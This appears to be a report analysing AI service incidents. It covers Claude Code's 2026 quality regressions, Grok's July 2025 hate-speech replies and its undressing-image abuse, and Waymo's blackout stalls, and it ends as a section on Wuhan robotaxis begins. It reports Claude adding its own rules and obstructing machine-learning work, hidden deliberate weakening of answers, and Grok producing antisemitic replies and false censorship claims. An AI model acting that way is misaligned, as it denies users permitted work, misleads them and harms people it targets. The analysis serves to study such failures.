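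Claude Code told users about the change in a dialog box, but many soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, yet most people kept the default. Fortune (2026) reported that subscribers to the Pro versions of Claude's desktop app and of Cowork, Anthropic's tool for general office tasks, could not change the setting at the time. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April.

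The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money. Anthropic caches a processed copy of each conversation so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text for every message. When a session has been idle for more than an hour, the copy is usually gone and the next message is expensive to process. To reduce the amount of text to process, engineers decided to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when the user came back.

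A bug made the program delete the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude could still see what it had done but gradually lost the record of why, so it repeated itself and used tools oddly. Each deletion also changed the conversation, so it no longer matched the stored copy and the servers had to process more text. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

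The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automatic test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments helped to hide it, much as the workaround of 2024 had hidden another, unrelated fault. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Automatic tests could also have triggered the bug only by recreating an hour's break. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on 10 April.

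The last change was a short addition to the system prompt. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, tended to give long answers. To save tokens, engineers told it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls (when it runs a command or opens a file) and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline in quality.

During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect on a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The postmortem attributes the problem to the instruction in combination with other prompt changes. It also describes Opus 4.7's wordiness as making the model smarter on hard problems. The words between tool calls probably serve as working notes, so limiting them leaves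 the model with less of a plan to follow.

A drop of this size is easy to miss. If 3% means three percentage points and the model succeeds on about half the tasks, then testing each version of the prompt on a separate set of 500 tasks gives a difference with a standard error of about 3.2 points. Engineers would need about 2,200 tasks per version for a three-point drop to be twice the standard error, or somewhat fewer if both versions tried the same tasks. Such drops are harder for outside observers to detect. In the discussion of the January fault, a co-author of the programming benchmark SWE-bench pointed out that a public tracker of Claude Code tested only 50 tasks once a day. He recommended 300 tasks, five to ten times a day.

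### Seven weeks of complaints

Anthropic began to investigate complaints in early March, when only the lower effort setting was in place. The deletion bug overlapped with that setting from 26 March to 7 April. No known fault was present for six days after 10 April. The length limit then took effect on the same day Opus 4.7 was released, so it was natural to blame the new model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users' symptoms varied widely depending on when they used the program and which features they relied on.

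For several weeks Anthropic's public explanation covered only its deliberate choices. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny, to an analysis claiming that the depth of Claude's reasoning had already fallen by about 67% by late February. He said that a change to the display had hidden the reasoning from saved transcripts and had probably misled the analysis. He also defended medium effort as a good balance of intelligence, speed and cost for most users. One developer answered that he had not known about the new default until the quality of the output fell, and that he had lost perhaps a day's work to the change.

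Cherny may well have been right about the transcripts, but the users were also right that something had gone wrong. When Axios asked about the complaints for *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), Anthropic pointed to a post by Cherny from 6 March. The article appeared on 16 April, six days after the deletion bug was fixed.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was saving it by giving them worse service. The company denied this to Axios. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, quotes the company's admission that demand had stretched its infrastructure, especially at peak hours. The evidence does not settle the motive, because all three changes were intended to reduce delays or the amount of text that the model processed or produced, and such savings free computing power whatever the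 reason for them, although the deletion bug increased the load.

Nobody has measured the total damage reliably. Nolan cites Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, who said his team had recorded a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. By contrast, the security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its tasks and the older Opus 4.1 in 51%. These figures compare models rather than versions of Claude Code, so they are a poor test of the harness faults. Some customers told reporters that they had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April, which partly compensated those whose allowances had run down too fast.

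Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre told LeadDev that the postmortem was a constructive step, but noted that it came roughly seven weeks after the first change. Anthropic could have disclosed the deletion bug on 10 April without waiting to explain everything else.

### What the 2025 remedies could have caught

The 2025 remedies may have helped with the part of the system Anthropic designed them for. In 2026 Anthropic could immediately confirm that the API and the inference system were unaffected, whereas in 2025 it had needed weeks to find faults there. But a check on the API sends its own prompts straight to the model, without Claude Code's system prompt, default effort or method of trimming long sessions, so it could miss all three faults.

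The length limit is the clearest testing failure. Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations in 2025, and in 2026 it had one that could reveal the drop, but engineers did not run it before the release. They should have run the full set of evaluations even for a two-sentence edit, in line with the advice in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*.

Continuous evaluation on the live service could have caught the deletion bug if it used the public version of Claude Code and left some sessions idle for an hour. Engineers could also have compared cache hit rates before and after long breaks in sessions. The bug caused repeated cache misses after these breaks, so this ordinary measure of cost might have exposed it sooner than any evaluation of Claude's answers.

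Better evaluations would have helped less with the lower effort setting, since Anthropic's tests had already shown a slight loss of capability. The company misjudged how much its users would mind. It could have learned more by following developers in an A/B test for a few weeks and asking about their finished work, or by offering medium effort as an option before making it the default.

### New promises and later incidents

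In April 2026 Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. Any change that might reduce Claude's intelligence would go through a gradual rollout and a soak period, which is a period of limited use that allows time for slow problems to appear.

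Anthropic also promised to improve its automated code reviewer. In a test on the changes that caused the deletion bug, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but a test on one known bug does not measure how many others the reviewer would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

In June, Anthropic deliberately weakened some answers from its new model, Claude Fable 5, without telling users. Infobae's *“Claude no sabotea el trabajo”, asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the hidden restrictions applied to certain requests about research on language models and were meant to stop competitors from using Claude to build rival systems. Anthropic had written in April that it never intentionally degraded its models. It withdrew the restrictions on 10 June after protests and said that it would tell users whenever it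 blocked or redirected a request. Hidden restrictions also make real faults harder to diagnose, because users cannot tell whether a poor answer results from a fault or a restriction.

Anthropic has since begun making changes faster. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week effort in August in which Claude wrote more than 3,000 changes to the website and desktop app, and engineers approved each one. The engineers put risky changes behind switches that could turn them off, and released the riskiest to employees first. Anthropic says none caused a customer-facing incident or a rollback. The result is impressive, although most of the work was on speed, which is much easier to measure than answer quality.

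In September Anthropic made medium effort the default again, this time for Claude Opus 5.5. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5*, the new model at medium effort matched or beat Opus 5 at high effort in the company's tests of coding and knowledge work. That is a better justification than the one in March, when Anthropic lowered the effort without changing the model. Developers still need to check their own applications, because a program that doesn't set the effort level moves from high to medium when it switches to the new model.

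Complaints returned in November, when people working on long machine-learning projects said that Claude was obstructing them. Infobae reports that Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied any sabotage and attributed some of the trouble to "excess caution". During a long task, Claude can set itself extra rules and keep following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic has seen this in Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, and in its own internal work. It is preparing a fix for future versions but has given no date. For now, it advises users to ask Claude to review its rules and drop those it no longer needs.

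## Grok's public replies on X, July 2025

When Claude Code gave a bad answer, usually only the developer who asked saw it. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers in public on Musk's social network, X. Anyone can type "@grok" in a post, and the chatbot's account replies in the same thread. People use it to check facts, ask about news or request jokes.

Bystanders can see Grok's public replies on X, just as they can watch the avatar in a bank lobby. On X, they also write part of the model's input, because the software gives it other people's posts along with the user's question. A reply can also name someone who never asked Grok anything. X also has a private Grok tab, where only the user sees the answers.

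### Sixteen hours live

On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that over that weekend the company added an instruction to Grok's system prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

xAI made a second change at about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July, updating code that handles posts before the language model receives them. The update brought back instructions that developers had retired but not deleted. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three that xAI later blamed. One told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending politically correct people. Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply. The third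 told it to answer like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

The second instruction looks harmless and probably helped Grok answer jokes with jokes, but it also led Grok to answer extremist posts with extremist replies. xAI's engineers identified the three lines by removing parts of the instructions, a method Anthropic later used on Claude Code's prompt.

xAI noticed the bad replies on Tuesday morning and disabled the public bot at about 3:13 pm Pacific time. That is 16 hours and 13 minutes after the update, which agrees with the 16 hours that the company gave. Michigan Public reports that the text replies stopped first and that Grok went on posting images for a while before those stopped too. CNN's report, by Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, puts the freeze on Tuesday evening, but 3:13 pm in California is already 6:13 pm in New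 York. By 6:08 pm Pacific time, Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) was carrying the company's first statement.

The private tab kept working throughout, which was sensible because the faulty code served only the public bot. xAI turned the public account back on when it posted its full explanation, late on Friday night in California and early on Saturday in New York. The bot had been off for a little over three days, roughly five times as long as the fault had been live.

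Undoing Monday night's update might have brought Grok back sooner, but on Tuesday the engineers did not yet know it was the cause. The weekend's prompt edit was at least as obvious a suspect, and they removed the edited line that day. Before the relaunch, according to xAI, they also ran what was effectively a regression test by simulating the posts and threads that had triggered Grok's bad replies.

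### How one reply attracted the next

The best-known thread began with a screenshot of a woman in a video. Grok linked her to an X account with the surname Steinberg and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in that month's Texas floods. The account appears to have been unrelated to the woman, and the video had been on TikTok since at least 2021. Grok then made an insinuating remark about the surname. When users asked what it meant, it answered with antisemitic stereotypes.

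Andrew Torba, founder of the far-right network Gab, gleefully drew attention to the replies. A user commenting on his post asked Grok which historical figure could best deal with the "problem", and it named Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts then goaded it further, while other users got it to write violent rape stories about people. According to the Daily Dot, the attention led users to post more strange replies from Grok, even after it emerged that the Steinberg account was probably fake.

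Grok was instructed to reflect the tone of a thread, so it built on any hate speech already there, and each reply gave the next user something worse to build on. Each shocking reply also showed users across X that Grok could be made to produce another.

A simple model shows how much the second effect matters. Suppose each extremist reply draws *v* new provocations from people who see it, and Grok answers a provocation with another extremist reply with probability *q*. Each extremist reply then leads, on average, to

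R = *v* × *q*

more of them. If R is below 1, the outburst dies out after 1/(1 − R) replies on average, counting the one that started it. If R is above 1, it tends to grow until somebody intervenes.

As a made-up example, suppose each bad reply draws three new provocations, so *v* is 3. If Grok falls for 1% of provocations (*q*), *R* is 0.03 and a single lapse leads to almost no others. If new instructions raise *q* to 40%, *R* becomes 1.2, and after ten rounds one bad reply has grown to a total of about 32. In the private tab, *v* is close to zero because only the user sees the answer. A test that sends prompts one at a time measures *q* but not *v*, so it would understate the danger of the public version.

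A filter that blocks 80% of extremist replies before they appear would cut R from 1.2 to 0.24. Deleting a reply an hour after it appears lowers R much less, because many of the people who will react have already seen it. xAI announced on Tuesday night that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, so it presumably had no adequate filter that morning. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget that he would have had a hate-speech detector running.

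Microsoft had met a similar audience in March 2016, when it released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, now X. Users baited Tay into racist and antisemitic statements, including praise for Hitler, within 24 hours of its release, and Microsoft took it down. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that the company launched Tay on a Wednesday and that its head of research, Peter Lee, apologised that Friday.

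Microsoft designed Tay to learn from its users, so abuse from one group could resurface in its conversations with others. In July 2025, Grok received hostile posts with each request and did not have to learn from them. This made Grok easier to repair, because xAI could delete a few instructions, whereas Microsoft would have had to separate what abusers had taught Tay from everything else. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that both bots seemed to take in live information from the internet, which he considers riskier.

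### Copies that outlast the reply

X began deleting the worst posts while Grok was still replying to users, and some asked Grok why. Information Age quotes its reply that "higher-ups at xAI" must have removed them after a backlash. A language model has no information about who deleted a post unless someone supplies it, but the reply turned the clean-up into another story about censorship. The company should have stopped Grok from replying before deleting its posts.

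By then users had copied the posts. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* describes screenshots circulating during the deletions, and the name "MechaHitler", which Grok had taken from a video game, became a meme.

The meme soon reappeared in answers from Grok 4, a new model xAI released that same week. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the meme and sometimes answered with that. xAI added a line to the prompt telling the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity (Willison, 2025). It later had to extend the line to cover cases in which the user asks for such a search. Deleting every original post would not have prevented this, because news reports about the scandal also contain the name.

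Grok's account added to the confusion because xAI also used it for official announcements, including the first statement of 8 July and the apology. When X briefly suspended the account in August 2025, nobody gave an official reason. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) reported that Grok generated several conflicting explanations, as well as claims that Musk was censoring it. A separate account for notices written by people would have shown readers which statements were official.

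### Gaps in xAI's explanation

xAI's account fits the worst hours well. The company said the fault was independent of the language model, and users did not report similar outbursts in the private tab. If the model alone had been responsible, they probably would have.

The code update explains less of Grok's earlier behavior. The Daily Dot mentions strange replies dating back to 5 July, two days before the update. The Decoder reports that The New York Times later tested Grok's old system prompts on 41 political questions. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 under the 16 May prompt, but took a position under the 6 July prompt. The weekend's prompt edit therefore seems to have shifted Grok's politics before the retired instructions returned. The Times used xAI's API, so its test did not reproduce the hostile threads.

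Messing doubted that the line about political incorrectness could explain the outburst and thought a change in training was more likely. If one such line determined whether Grok produced Nazi rhetoric, he said, that would be like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. He said this before xAI named the other three instructions, but his objection applies to them too. An instruction to match a post's tone, for example, should not be enough to make a well-trained model praise Hitler.

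Musk said Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which points to the same weakness in the model. xAI's statement names a single root cause, but I think the evidence fits a combination of three: a model that gave in too easily, a prompt that encouraged provocation, and code that instructed the model to copy the thread.

xAI's repair was also uneven. The company had withdrawn the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt, yet The Decoder found a similar one in the prompt for Grok 4. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that xAI had released the new model without a safety report, which left outsiders unable to tell what the company had tested.

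### What the safeguards of May covered

Eight weeks before the July failure, xAI had announced measures against a similar one. At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the public bot's prompt without authorisation. Grok began answering unrelated questions by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that a South African court and experts have rejected. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a user who had asked about a baseball player's salary. The behaviour stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of the replies. According to The Decoder, xAI restored the previous prompt, and it had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

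Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists the new safeguards. xAI would publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so the public could comment on every change. It would also stop employees from editing the prompt without review and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automatic systems had missed.

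Publishing the prompt file helped outsiders see the weekend's edit and its removal on 8 July. It helped much less with the retired instructions. Code added them to the prompt while the service was running, so someone reading the published file would probably not have seen them.

The review rule had the same gap. It covered edits to the prompt, but the July fault came from a code update, which xAI never described as unauthorised. A more useful check would record the complete text that reaches the model, compare it with the approved version and raise an alarm if they differ. This would have detected the changes in both May and July, regardless of who made them or where.

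The monitoring is harder to judge because xAI has not said whether its new team or the public spotted the problem first. Even if staff noticed only at noon, they left the bot running for more than three hours afterwards. Investigating for that long is reasonable when a prompt edit has made answers slightly worse, as with Claude Code's length limit, but not when the bot is insulting people in public. The staff on duty needed the authority to pause the bot first and look for the cause later.

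### Restricting Grok's images, January 2026

The July fault was confined to one channel, so xAI could close that channel. Its next large failure involved a function available in several places. Just before Christmas 2025, Grok gained an "edit image" button that could alter any picture on X, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*. Some people used it to digitally undress women and children in real photographs.

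Researcher Genevieve Oh studied the images that the Grok account posted over 24 hours. She estimated that it posted 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, or 85% of the account's images (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). The five other leading sites for such material averaged 79 an hour. Grok also posted its images directly in public threads, often where the person in the photograph would see them.

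X first responded on 3 January by threatening to suspend users who created illegal images. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that X announced no change to Grok itself. The first restriction came on 9 January, more than two weeks after the button appeared, when the company limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers, whom it could in theory identify.

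The British prime minister's office called this insulting to victims and said it turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". Henry Ajder, a deepfake specialist, pointed out that people can give false details and use temporary payment methods, and that identifying an offender does not stop the image. Ashley St. Clair, a victim and the mother of one of Musk's children, said many of the accounts that targeted her were already verified. When Nolan asked for comment, xAI sent an automatic reply accusing the media of lying.

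Restricting image generation on X to subscribers may also have left the volume high. Nobody has published subscribers' share of the images, but if it was only a tenth, they could still have produced 670 an hour, more than eight times the average of the other sites. The restriction made the output less visible on X, but TechSpot also found that anyone could still generate images in the separate Grok app.

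A stronger restriction followed on 14 January. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, quotes X's safety team, which said it had blocked the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers. The team said X would also block the generation of such images where they were illegal. Unlike the earlier limit to subscribers, this restricted what Grok could do rather than who could use it. But when The Washington Times (2026) tried the edit button the next afternoon, free users could still alter pictures. The test showed that the limit to subscribers was not fully enforced, but it did not show that users could still undress people.

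Indonesia and Malaysia had by then blocked Grok. Free Malaysia Today's *Access to Grok on X restored* (2026) reports that Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January after X promised further safeguards. Malaysia relied on the company's explanation and an early confirmation of the measures. Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

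The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. Among other things, it is examining whether X reassessed the risks to users before making a significant change to its service, a duty described by Mann (2026) in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*. Adding a button that edits anyone's photograph could well count as such a change, and a tester could easily have thought to try undressing someone with it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open on 14 October, when the regulator began deciding whether X had broken the law. Ofcom can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

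A European Union ban on AI systems that digitally undress people without their consent took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced its existing ones, which already required large platforms to deal with systemic risks.

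## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in traffic: San Francisco 2025 and Wuhan 2026

Unlike xAI when it turned off Grok's public account, a company that suspends a driverless taxi (robotaxi) service still has to get its cars off the road. Two fleets faced this problem. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, waiting at dark traffic lights. On 31 March 2026, about 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan.

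### Stopping at the kerb and stopping in a lane

A driverless car that cannot finish its trip has to come to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation, defines this condition without specifying where the car stops.

At a kerb, other traffic can pass, passengers can step onto the pavement, and the car can wait an hour for a mechanic. In a live lane, every driver who comes up behind has to notice that the car is not moving and brake in time. A driver travelling at speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, needs a distance of

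*vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

A driver travelling at 80 kilometres an hour needs about 69 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared. Around a bend or behind a lorry, the driver may not see a stopped robotaxi from that far away. The robotaxi's passengers cannot easily get out either, because they would be stepping into the same traffic.

Sometimes a car should still stop where it is. If its cameras or steering are faulty, driving another 200 metres to find a kerb may be riskier than standing still. That reason does not apply when the cameras and steering work and the car is only waiting for a person to answer a question.

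*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that Waymo's cars send their questions to a remote assistance team of "fleet response" agents. A car that waits for them in a traffic lane is stationary, but this is not the kind of safe stop the public probably imagines.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that stopping in traffic affects how regulators should classify the car. At level 4, the driving system must reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help, while at level 3 a human has to take over on request. If a car pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks it arguably belongs at level 3. For four years he has asked for a minimum standard in the definition of minimal risk condition, so that not every stop qualifies.

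### The blackout of 20 December

The San Francisco power cut began with a fire at a PG&E substation. Fortune (2025) reported that 130,000 homes and businesses were without power, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark along major roads, police directed traffic at some intersections, and the city advised people to stay at home.

Waymo's software was designed to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, where every driver halts and then takes a turn. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its account of the day, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Sometimes, though, the software sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

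Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state bodies that regulate robotaxis. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for some hours. At about 3 pm, the company began calling some cars back to their depots because its own buildings were losing power. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above usual, answers slowed, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for a reply. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended rides and worked faster to park the cars or bring them in. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

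Waymo did not say at first how many cars had stalled. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told the commission in January of a "small number of instances" of cars obstructing emergency vehicles, and declined to give more figures. Three weeks later, the company chose to disclose a total of 1,593 stops.

The 1,593 events were stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. People have since misread that total as a number of cars. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, writes of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalling, but only 829 Waymo cars spent any time in the blacked-out area between noon and 11 pm, with an average of almost two stops each.

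The total is only a rough measure of disruption. It includes cars held up by ordinary jams or stopped behind another stationary vehicle, and Waymo argues that only an expert review could establish whether a particular car needed help. It also counts a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one. In more than 96% of the events, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. SFCTA's figure of 63 manual retrievals is consistent with this, at 4% of 1,593, although some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

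Even if all of these stops had happened at dark signals, the cars would have stopped fewer than once for every four crossings. That average is not bad for such an unusual situation. The damage came from so many cars stopping in the same part of the city on the same evening.

### How a backlog forms

A hypothetical example shows how quickly a helpful precaution can jam a city's traffic. A company has 1,000 cars and ten remote helpers. Each request takes a helper one minute to answer, so together they can answer 600 an hour. On an ordinary day the cars send 100 requests an hour, so nobody waits long and the helpers are idle most of the time.

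In a blackout the cars send 1,000 requests an hour. The queue then grows by 400 an hour. A car that asks for help after one hour has 400 requests ahead of it, and at 600 answers an hour it will wait 40 minutes. In general, if requests arrive at a rate λ, the helpers answer at a rate μ, and λ is larger than μ, a new request made at time *t* has to wait

*W* = (λ − μ)*t*/μ.

The formula assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, which is too pessimistic for long blackouts because a waiting car sends no new ones. If each moving car sends one request an hour, the queue levels off at 400 stationary cars, because the remaining 600 send as many requests as the helpers can answer. The queue takes more than an hour to reach that point. The wait then stays at 40 minutes until the blackout ends, with two-fifths of the fleet stationary at any moment.

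Real queues can be worse than this. Smith has seen robotaxi companies use inadequate systems to sort and assign requests, and he suspects that this can make delays spiral. Images from San Francisco showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If a helper first answers the car at the back of such a group, that car is cleared to move but still blocked, and it may have to send another request. Somebody has to release the front car first, but software that treats every car as a separate case can't identify it. Smith labels this as speculation. Waymo has since told the city that it has worked on a triage system for operational problems, which suggests that its old way of setting priorities needed improvement.

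The company in the example could keep up with 1,000 requests an hour by hiring seven more helpers, for a total of 17, but the extra seven would have almost nothing to do on most days of the year. Cutting requests by 40% would work just as well.

A canary release would not have revealed the problem, because the fault appears only when the whole fleet requests help at once. If the company had sent only 50 cars into a blackout, they would have made 50 requests an hour, and ten helpers would have answered each one promptly. Finding the fault takes a load test, in which engineers send the real helpers many simultaneous requests from simulated cars. Waymo comes close to acknowledging this when it says it is refining its checks "to match our current scale". The procedure had worked in earlier outages, but the fleet had since grown too large for it.

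### Forty minutes for an ambulance

The city's side of the evening appears in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency filed with the same commission on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments. Fire department records identify three cases in which a Waymo car got in the way:

- At 2:20 pm the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic, and firefighters had to move it to make room for the units behind them.
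- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo on its way. Staff called the company's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The filing gives no information about the patient.
- At 5:32 pm the city sent crews to a fire near Grant Avenue and sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area. A Waymo blocked one of the units anyway. At 5:53 a dispatcher who had called about it was still on hold.

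The substation case happened more than two and a half hours before the time Waymo gives for the backlog, so something other than a long queue for remote assistance must have kept that car in the firefighters' way.

Waymo's hotline for emergency services also jammed. Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls. According to the city, they were on hold for most of that time, and one staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. Their dispatch centre was receiving about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

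When a robotaxi is in their path, San Francisco firefighters first try hand signals. If the car does not respond, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it can release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. The second and third steps depend on someone at the company answering, so the routine is reasonable for one car at a quiet time but least reliable when the company is busiest. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, the fire department's deputy chief, Pat Rabbitt, describes a firefighter dealing in person with a Waymo that had entered an emergency scene it should have avoided.

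Across the city, officials identified 42 reports involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved blocked public transport, and one vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The busiest period was between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its rides. This can happen because the taxis still have to return through dark intersections after rides are suspended, and may send a request for help at each one.

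The city believes these numbers miss many incidents, because staff do not stop to write reports during an emergency. But it also concedes that it cannot clearly separate the problems caused by the cars from those caused by the blackout. Most of the extra emergency calls were unrelated to robotaxis.

Its complaint about the hotline is harder to answer, because the hotline had failed before. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo. In December the mayor had to contact the company again. A drill in which several dispatchers called at once would have served as a regression test for the June failure and taken a few people an hour.

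### Waymo's repairs and the city's demands

By the end of January, Waymo had made two changes to address the backlog. A sudden rise in requests about dead traffic signals now triggers an internal alert, and the company can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests.

Both would help with the invented queue. On 20 December, about 55 minutes passed between the rise in requests and the suspension. If an alert had led the imaginary company to act after ten minutes, 67 cars would have been waiting instead of about 370, and a new request would have taken under seven minutes. Marking the region goes further, because if it brings requests below 600 an hour, the queue never forms.

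Cars that ask fewer questions also make more decisions that nobody checks first. Treating a dark signal as a four-way stop is wrong where a police officer is directing traffic, as some were that evening. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company recalled its software in November 2026, partly over intersections that people were controlling by hand. The cars' earlier caution was therefore partly justified. A car could keep some of it by asking earlier, while it still has room to pull over, and by waiting at the kerb if nobody answers.

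The marking also has to reach the cars. Smith points out that if the blackout had taken down all wireless communication, Waymo's cars could not have received remote help. They could not have received news of the blackout either.

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, told Fortune that he saw a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. He thought an earthquake would be a far more serious test. He also thought Waymo should have suspended service earlier, and the timeline supports him. Signals had been failing since noon, and by 3 pm Waymo's own depots were losing power, so the company had reason to reduce the number of cars on the road before the requests piled up. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal that the episode showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

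Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue requiring new rules, because its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals and it had already identified improvements. It also opposes a required response time for the staff who support passengers, arguing that staffing needs change as a fleet grows and as cars learn to operate without human help. That is a fair objection to a rule that sets the number of staff, but a weaker one to a rule that sets how quickly someone must answer an emergency dispatcher's call, because the company could choose how to meet it.

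San Francisco asked the state to require written emergency plans that expand with fleet size, joint exercises to test them, and data on the number, location, and duration of stops. Waymo treats the detailed data in its regular reports as confidential and described its disclosure of the December total as a one-off.

At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption and accepted that first responders should not have to clear its cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that ride-hailing drivers and Teamsters used the hearing to call for robotaxis to be taken off the streets. According to SFCTA, Waymo would not tell the supervisors how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote staff it has for each car, or when it would have more capacity. The staffing ratio matters most, because nobody outside the company can judge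 whether the repairs are sufficient without it. In the invented queue, ten helpers for 1,000 cars lead to a 40-minute wait, while 20 helpers lead to none. If the ratio is commercially sensitive, Waymo could give it to the regulator in confidence.

AB 1777, which California passed in 2024, covers part of this problem by setting out how robotaxi companies must deal with emergency services. It did not bind Waymo during the blackout because its start date was 1 July 2026. The law requires a dedicated emergency phone line and a voice link to each car. It also lets emergency officials send a geofencing message, which marks an area as closed, and gives the company two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area.

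By that standard, Waymo would have had until 5:34 pm to direct its cars away from the Grant Avenue fire. But the deadline is for sending the instruction, not for clearing the street. A car stuck behind another car, or waiting for a human to confirm its next move, can receive the instruction on time and stay where it is.

### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

Apollo Go's largest fleet in China is in Wuhan. It has more than 1,000 fully driverless cars, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. On the evening of 31 March 2026, people began calling the police about cars stopped in the middle of main roads.

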